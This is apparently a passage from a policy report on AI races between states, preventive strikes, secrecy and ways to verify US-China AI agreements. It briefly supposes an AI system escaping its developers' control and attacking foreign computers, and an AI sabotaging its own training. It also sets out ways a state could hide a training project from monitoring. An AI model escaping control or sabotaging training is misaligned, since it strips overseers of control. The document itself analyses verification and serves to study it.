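The result depends heavily on how much the attacker would lose by striking. If it would lose more than 100 by bombing a nuclear-armed rival, as it might, no amount of suspicion would justify the attack. This is close to the view of Rendall and colleagues, who find such a war hard to imagine. Covert sabotage might lose the attacker only 5, and it would then act on a suspicion of 5%. Hiding is therefore much more likely to provoke hacking than a missile strike.

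### Secret investment and preventive war

The example treats the share of dangerous projects as fixed, but a government's decision to start one may depend on whether it expects to be caught. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes this decision in a model of military investment. It challenges the idea that a large, rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war, because most such shifts come from investments that states can choose not to make.

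If a state's investment in a weapon is perfectly visible, the result is peace. The state doesn't invest because it knows that its rival would attack before the investment paid off. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building one.

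In the example, this makes the 20% case unstable. If nobody attacks hidden projects, starting a dangerous one carries no penalty, so more governments will be tempted to do it. Once the share of dangerous projects passes 30%, hidden projects are no longer safe from attack. With perfect visibility, the strikes in the bottom row of the table might never happen, because governments would expect them and not start dangerous projects.

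The peaceful result requires a threat that the attacker could carry out without unacceptable losses, a target that can stop in time, and an attacker that leaves the target alone once it has stopped. Iran's experience gives governments reason to doubt the last condition. In the model, the danger of secrecy comes from the temptation to invest, so it is greatest where a secret success would bring a large and sudden advantage. Iraq in 2003 fits the other half of the argument, since it had no nuclear weapons programme left but could not convince the US government of this before the invasion.

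States may prefer secrecy even when they know it raises the risk of war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states conceal their military strength because this helps them bargain. They also cite Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who found that a strong state's estimate of how soon a weaker one will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is building one. A state developing AI could thus reduce the danger by showing that a known project is years from completion, but it would have a strong reason to hide a project that is months away.

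An adversary can also become less suspicious without inspecting the project. Patell and Guest distinguish three things an adversary of the United States might be unsure of: whether AI can bring decisive dominance, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. In another invented example, the adversary puts these chances at 80%, 70% and 70%. Their product is 39%, enough to justify a strike in the earlier example. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 50%, the product falls to 28% and the adversary waits.

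A government can't easily reassure a rival that it will show restraint, because an aggressive government could make the same promise until it had the power to break it. A sincere government might also be replaced, or change its mind once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if the adversary has realistic doubts about American capabilities. Secrecy about capabilities might therefore help, although it could also make the adversary expect the worst.

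### When the prize outweighs the danger

In RAND's main model of an AGI race, both countries know all the payoffs. The model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning, *x*, is below a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

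A country that accelerates raises its expected prize by *T* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), whatever its rival does. If *T* is greater than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would be better off holding back. If *c* is greater than *T*, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

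This makes it possible to calculate when secrecy matters. A country that accelerates always gains *T*, but it loses *c* only if its rival was holding back, since otherwise the danger exists anyway. If *q* is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint is better when *qc* is greater than *T*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that *T* is 16. If *c* is 10, accelerating is better even when the rival is certain to be holding back, so revealing the rival's progress would not change the decision. If *c* is 20, restraint is better only when the country is more than 80% sure that its rival is holding back, but if *c* is 160, it needs to be only 10% sure.

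Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. The chance that it does not arrive in a given period is *p*. Meanwhile, each country earns ordinary returns from AI, *C* if both hold back and *F* if it alone accelerates. If the countries cannot react to each other's past choices, restraint is stable when (*T* − *c*)(1 − *p*)/*p* is less than *C* − *F*. With *T* at 16 and *c* at 10, *C* must exceed *F* by more than about 0.7 if *p* is 90%, and by more than 6 if *p* is 50%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. But *C* probably does not exceed *F* at all, because a country that accelerates alone can usually sell better products.

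Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently after any breach by the other. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat is enough if mutual restraint brings better ordinary returns than a mutual race. The threat works only if a country can detect the other's breach, so a hidden programme weakens it.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to detect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a state that secretly breaks a pause and has a limited window before its head start becomes secure, while inspectors find evidence at random intervals. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, though a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. It is therefore much easier to deter a rational state than to stop one determined to cheat. If the window shrank to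 three months, inspectors would have to find evidence four times as often to provide the same deterrence.

### Sabotage and repeated play

Root starts from a one-off game that ends in mutual sabotage. He then adds repeated play, powerful new weapons that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and the possibility of what he calls preemptive strikes. A strike to stop a rival from reaching AGI would be preventive as this report uses the term. Each addition makes competition more intense and less stable.

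Abraham and colleagues conclude that repeated play can support restraint, while Root concludes that it makes matters worse. The difference presumably comes from what happens between rounds. In Abraham and colleagues' work, countries have ordinary future profits to protect, and neither can destroy the other's project. A country that expects sabotage, or a sudden breakthrough that could disarm it, expects less from the future and so has more reason to act now.

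Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other states. Like Abraham and colleagues, he therefore makes cooperation depend on both governments fearing the technology as well as each other.

### Whether fear of disaster leads to restraint

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, players decide when to deploy AGI, and the expected cost of a disaster does not affect how soon they deploy it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a costlier war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits can expect to survive.

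This result assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster, since the rival will deploy its own AGI anyway. In the RAND model, this means *q* is zero, so *c* drops out of the calculation. The assumption is reasonable for a state that is sure its rival won't stop. It is much less reasonable if the rival is waiting too, and secrecy could lead each state to assume the other will deploy when neither was about to.

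*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a pause by both countries removes the danger, while racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that can be far worse than losing. As a simplified example, suppose two equally capable countries compete for a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe (not the ordinary returns in the RAND model). Mutual restraint is stable when *C* is above about 2.3, because racing alone is then worth less than 0.5.

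In the full model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as Armstrong and colleagues also found. A country that is well ahead may prefer to pause, while the one behind races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues therefore don't treat a visible lead as a guarantee of safety.

They also find that pausing can make sense in more cases when states are unsure what it takes to build a superintelligence. This uncertainty is about the technology, so a state does not create it just by hiding how capable it is. But a state that had secretly built a superintelligence could preserve its rivals' uncertainty by not announcing it, which might keep them from racing. If the news leaked, they would learn that superintelligence was possible and that another country already had it.

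## Reaching an AI agreement when each side fears a hidden project

An agreement to limit AI development would have to reassure each government that the other had no hidden project. Inspectors could help, but a government that fears sabotage or bombing has reason to keep them out even if it has no secret project. Researchers have designed ways around this problem, and two groups have written detailed plans for an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments discussed AI at several meetings in 2026 but have not announced any way to check each other's projects.

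### How much an inspector can safely see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when an agreement to hold back would leave both better off. They find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. In their model, if inspection did no harm, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

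Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or identify targets for a strike. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

An invented example shows how a threat of attack affects this balance. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating successfully and loses 1 if inspectors catch it. It then has no incentive to cheat if the chance of getting caught is at least 75%. Suppose also that its rival gains 100 by destroying the state's AI project but loses 40 by attacking, whether or not the attack works. The rival will attack if the chance of success is above 40%. Finally, suppose that better inspections make attacks more likely to succeed, so that the chance of a successful attack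 is always half the chance of catching a cheat. Both sides can then accept inspections that catch a cheat 75% to 80% of the time, because these deter cheating without prompting an attack.

If the rival finds a form of sabotage that loses it only 25, the inspected state can't safely allow a detection rate above 50%, and no deal is possible. The threat of sabotage also helps deter cheating, because it makes getting caught worse. If a cheat would lose 2 instead of 1, a 60% detection rate would be enough, but that is still more than the state can allow. A threat therefore helps an agreement when only cheats have to fear it. MAIM reserves sabotage for states that cross a red line, but a rival prepared for sabotage could use the same methods on an honest project.

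Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces after 1991 because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have learned from them how he protected himself. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

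The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself, so the negotiators settled for less access. American officials also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

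The trade-off between verifying an AI agreement and exposing sites to attack probably matters more for sabotage than for bombing. An inspector could add little to what a missile crew already knows, but could tell a saboteur which machines hold the newest model, how the cooling works and who has access to the network.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Katzke and Futerman draw on a theory by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who sort technologies by two properties: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will also see a great deal that is unrelated to the inspection.

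| | Few other uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: limits are possible, mostly without inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits are possible with intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons and military satellites: agreements almost always fail |

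Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right corner. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of who possesses them, and accept that they will detect violations only afterwards, which would help little if a violation involved a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think a superintelligence project would be an exception. It would need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI. It would also not be integrated into the economy, since superintelligence doesn't exist yet and nobody depends on it. States could keep its training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

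They also argue that verification can work even when it is far from perfect. In one example, the United States thinks a superintelligence of its own would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. Inspections that lowered its estimate for China from 20% to below 10% would change that decision, even if they couldn't rule out a Chinese project.

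This argument is more convincing about whether a giant project exists than about its purpose. The largest clusters also train commercial models, and a company building its next product may be doing much of the same work as a government seeking superintelligence. A treaty would have to define where one becomes the other, the difficulty Abecassis raised about red lines. The claim about integration has a similar weakness. Amazon supplies computing to both the public and the Pentagon, so an inspector who visited such a company could learn about much more than superintelligence. Separating the machines would help, but it would have to happen before inspections began.

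### Looking for an undeclared project

A hidden project would need chips, electricity, buildings and people. Inspectors may do best to start with chips, because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and later check that each was where its owner said it was. It would be harder to track chips sold before the counting began, and any that a state made for itself.

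A state could more easily explain away a secret AI project's electricity use than hide it. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which infrared cameras on satellites can detect. But an aluminium smelter or an ordinary commercial data centre can use as much power. Satellites can also watch construction but may not reveal its purpose, as with China's Third Front.

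People can also reveal a secret project, sometimes by their silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Insiders could disclose what a building was for, so the United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify AI agreements. That protection would do little for someone whose own government was running the secret project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation.

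Together these signs would probably expose a project on the scale of today's frontier, but smaller projects may become dangerous. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a million chips three months, or 250,000 chip-years. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 25 years to do this. If better algorithms cut the computation required to a tenth, the site would need two and a half years. It would draw 14 megawatts and look much like any other data centre.

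Dispersed computing could have a similar effect, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, more than even the Chinese government could enlist in secret.

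But a government would have better options than phones, such as dividing AI chips among a dozen medium-sized sites connected by private cable. Sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second but less than two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second. Each site would look ordinary, so tracking chips is likely to work for longer than searching for suspicious buildings.

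### Checking a known data centre without learning its secrets

Inspectors know where a declared data centre is, but not what it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that tap every cable carrying information into or out of the data centre. The devices compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later pick some of the traffic and require the owner to submit the original to a separate facility, which checks it against the rules while keeping its contents confidential. Another device at the data centre's boundary would remove hidden signals that these checks could miss.

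The auditor would need to check only a small share of the work. If it checks one batch in a thousand, chosen at random, a cheat who runs 5,000 forbidden batches has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check. This assumes that the auditor recognises a forbidden batch, which may be difficult if the cheat disguises training as ordinary use.

An agreement would also be easier to reach if neither government had to trust hardware that the other could have tampered with. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that doesn't require chips that both sides trust. The design separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, which is done on computers with no outside connection. It may later use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

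These designs do for AI roughly what the sensor at the missile factory did for the 1987 treaty, and they could ease the trade-off considerably if they work. Some risk of leaks would remain, because the idea behind a better training method might fit on a page, even though a trained model is so large that smuggling it out through a narrow channel would take a very long time. The designs also would not help find an undeclared second data centre.

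### Two plans for an agreement

MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone could build it safely. Members would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, well below what the leading models of 2023 required. MIRI acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the limits would hurt industry, but considers a race worse.

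The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* predicted a disastrous race, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan starts with a temporary pause and then lets development continue slowly and in the open. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other countries check that it does.

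The two plans deal with hidden projects in almost opposite ways. MIRI's draft tries to deny them resources by limiting the number of chips that could go missing and restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Without the research restrictions, better algorithms would steadily make small hidden clusters more dangerous. But research is much easier to hide than chips, so enforcing these restrictions would mean watching individual scientists closely.

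Plan A instead relies on open projects staying ahead of hidden ones. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. As a rough illustration, if everyone's computing power doubled each year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be between six and seven years behind.

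That lead protects the open projects only while they keep advancing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that a complete halt cannot stop every covert project, and that the risk of one succeeding grows the longer the halt lasts. This is a serious objection to MIRI's draft. But Plan A has its own problem, because hidden projects could use its open research without contributing anything in return. The scenario has a Chinese company make progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release, and calls this a potential "huge gift" to covert projects. Plan A's protection therefore depends heavily on hidden projects having too few chips to use what they read.

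### Agreements that still depend on force

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence would need little enforcement. They argue that if states trusted each other not to build superintelligence, none would have a reason to build it, and the fear of war might deter any that were tempted. They contrast this with a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

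MIRI's draft agreement is closer to Yudkowsky's position. If there is credible evidence that any state, including one outside the agreement, is trying to build a superintelligence, members would be allowed to sabotage its project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. They would normally have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions. An honest state would be safer than under MAIM if everyone accepted the same standard of evidence, but a rival could still act on a mistaken report about a hidden site.

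Plan A tries to let each side destroy the other's new computing hardware without killing anyone. Each would hold a kill switch for any hardware the other had added since the deal, or both would build their new data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new machines without bombing the other's territory. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

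The threat would work only against machines whose location the rival knows. Suppose a state hides 1% of its computing power and declares the rest. If each side destroyed the other's declared machines, the hidden 1% could become the most powerful AI cluster in the world. The threat would therefore give a state some reason to keep a secret reserve, much as fear of an air raid led China to build backup factories. Plan A would need very good chip tracking to prevent such reserves.

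In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that deliberately making data centres vulnerable could invite seizure, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. An owner might also rush to use them before losing them. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, although they are sovereign countries with interests of their own.

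An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains how the two countries could destroy each other's computing but not how they would settle a dispute first. In the 2031 episode, the American president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critique also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while deciding that AI had become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. China might trigger the destruction on purpose if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's.

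One Plan A author replied that the procedure had been left loose deliberately and that a better one would be welcome. The author argued that open research and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present, when governments have neither. That may be true of open research, but the case for the kill switches is weaker, because they would give each government a quick new way to cripple its rival's economy, which it might use in a quarrel unrelated to AI.

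### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals could cooperate on safety well before agreeing to any limits. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and neither country wanted the other to have an accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI.

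Joint work on AI safety between rivals could create four dangers. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. The first danger is common because some safety methods also improve performance. For example, training models on human ratings has made them both safer and more useful.

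Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than the others. Verification research, such as work on proving how much computing a training run used, helps confirm claims about a system without improving the system. A rival might try to build a flaw into a verification method so that it could cheat later, but the partners could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights, mostly record what everyone already knows.

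Cooperating on shared infrastructure is harder, since a cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Some evaluations are harder too. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques would help anyone who wanted to use the model in an attack. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk. These are expert judgements about kinds of research, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure how much safety each kind would add.

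A state with a hidden project would also worry that taking part might reveal how far it had come. It could help define what counts as an incident without giving anything away, but if its scientists suddenly asked how to test for an AI that sabotages its own training, the other side might wonder why they needed to know. The hidden team could still safely read published research, so a government that suspects its rival of running such a project has a selfish reason to publish safety findings that add little to capabilities.

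### What the 2026 talks can and cannot verify

American and Chinese leaders began discussing AI only in 2023. The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues count this as an example of cooperation between rivals. But the agreement relies on each country's word, because inspecting a missile would not reveal what software would advise the president in a crisis.

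President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in May 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control and began attacking computers abroad, because a quick explanation might stop the victim from blaming a government. But each side chooses what to report, and a state with a hidden project would have much the same reason to lie about an accident as the Soviet Union had after Sverdlovsk.

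At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a text, it would be hard to define a violation, let alone detect one.

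On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed a broader agreement. He said his government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Only the independent checks could verify anything, and their value would depend on who carried them out and whether they included governments' own projects. A compact that covered only companies could improve safety at Anthropic or OpenAI without affecting a secret military laboratory.

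The US-China dialogue could begin with a joint test of verification methods rather than a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to develop ways of monitoring nuclear tests, and the results helped them reach arms control agreements. The Institute for Progress wants industry and the American government to build a fully verifiable data centre. If they let Chinese engineers try to evade its monitoring, both countries could learn how well the methods work before either had to open a sensitive data centre to inspection.
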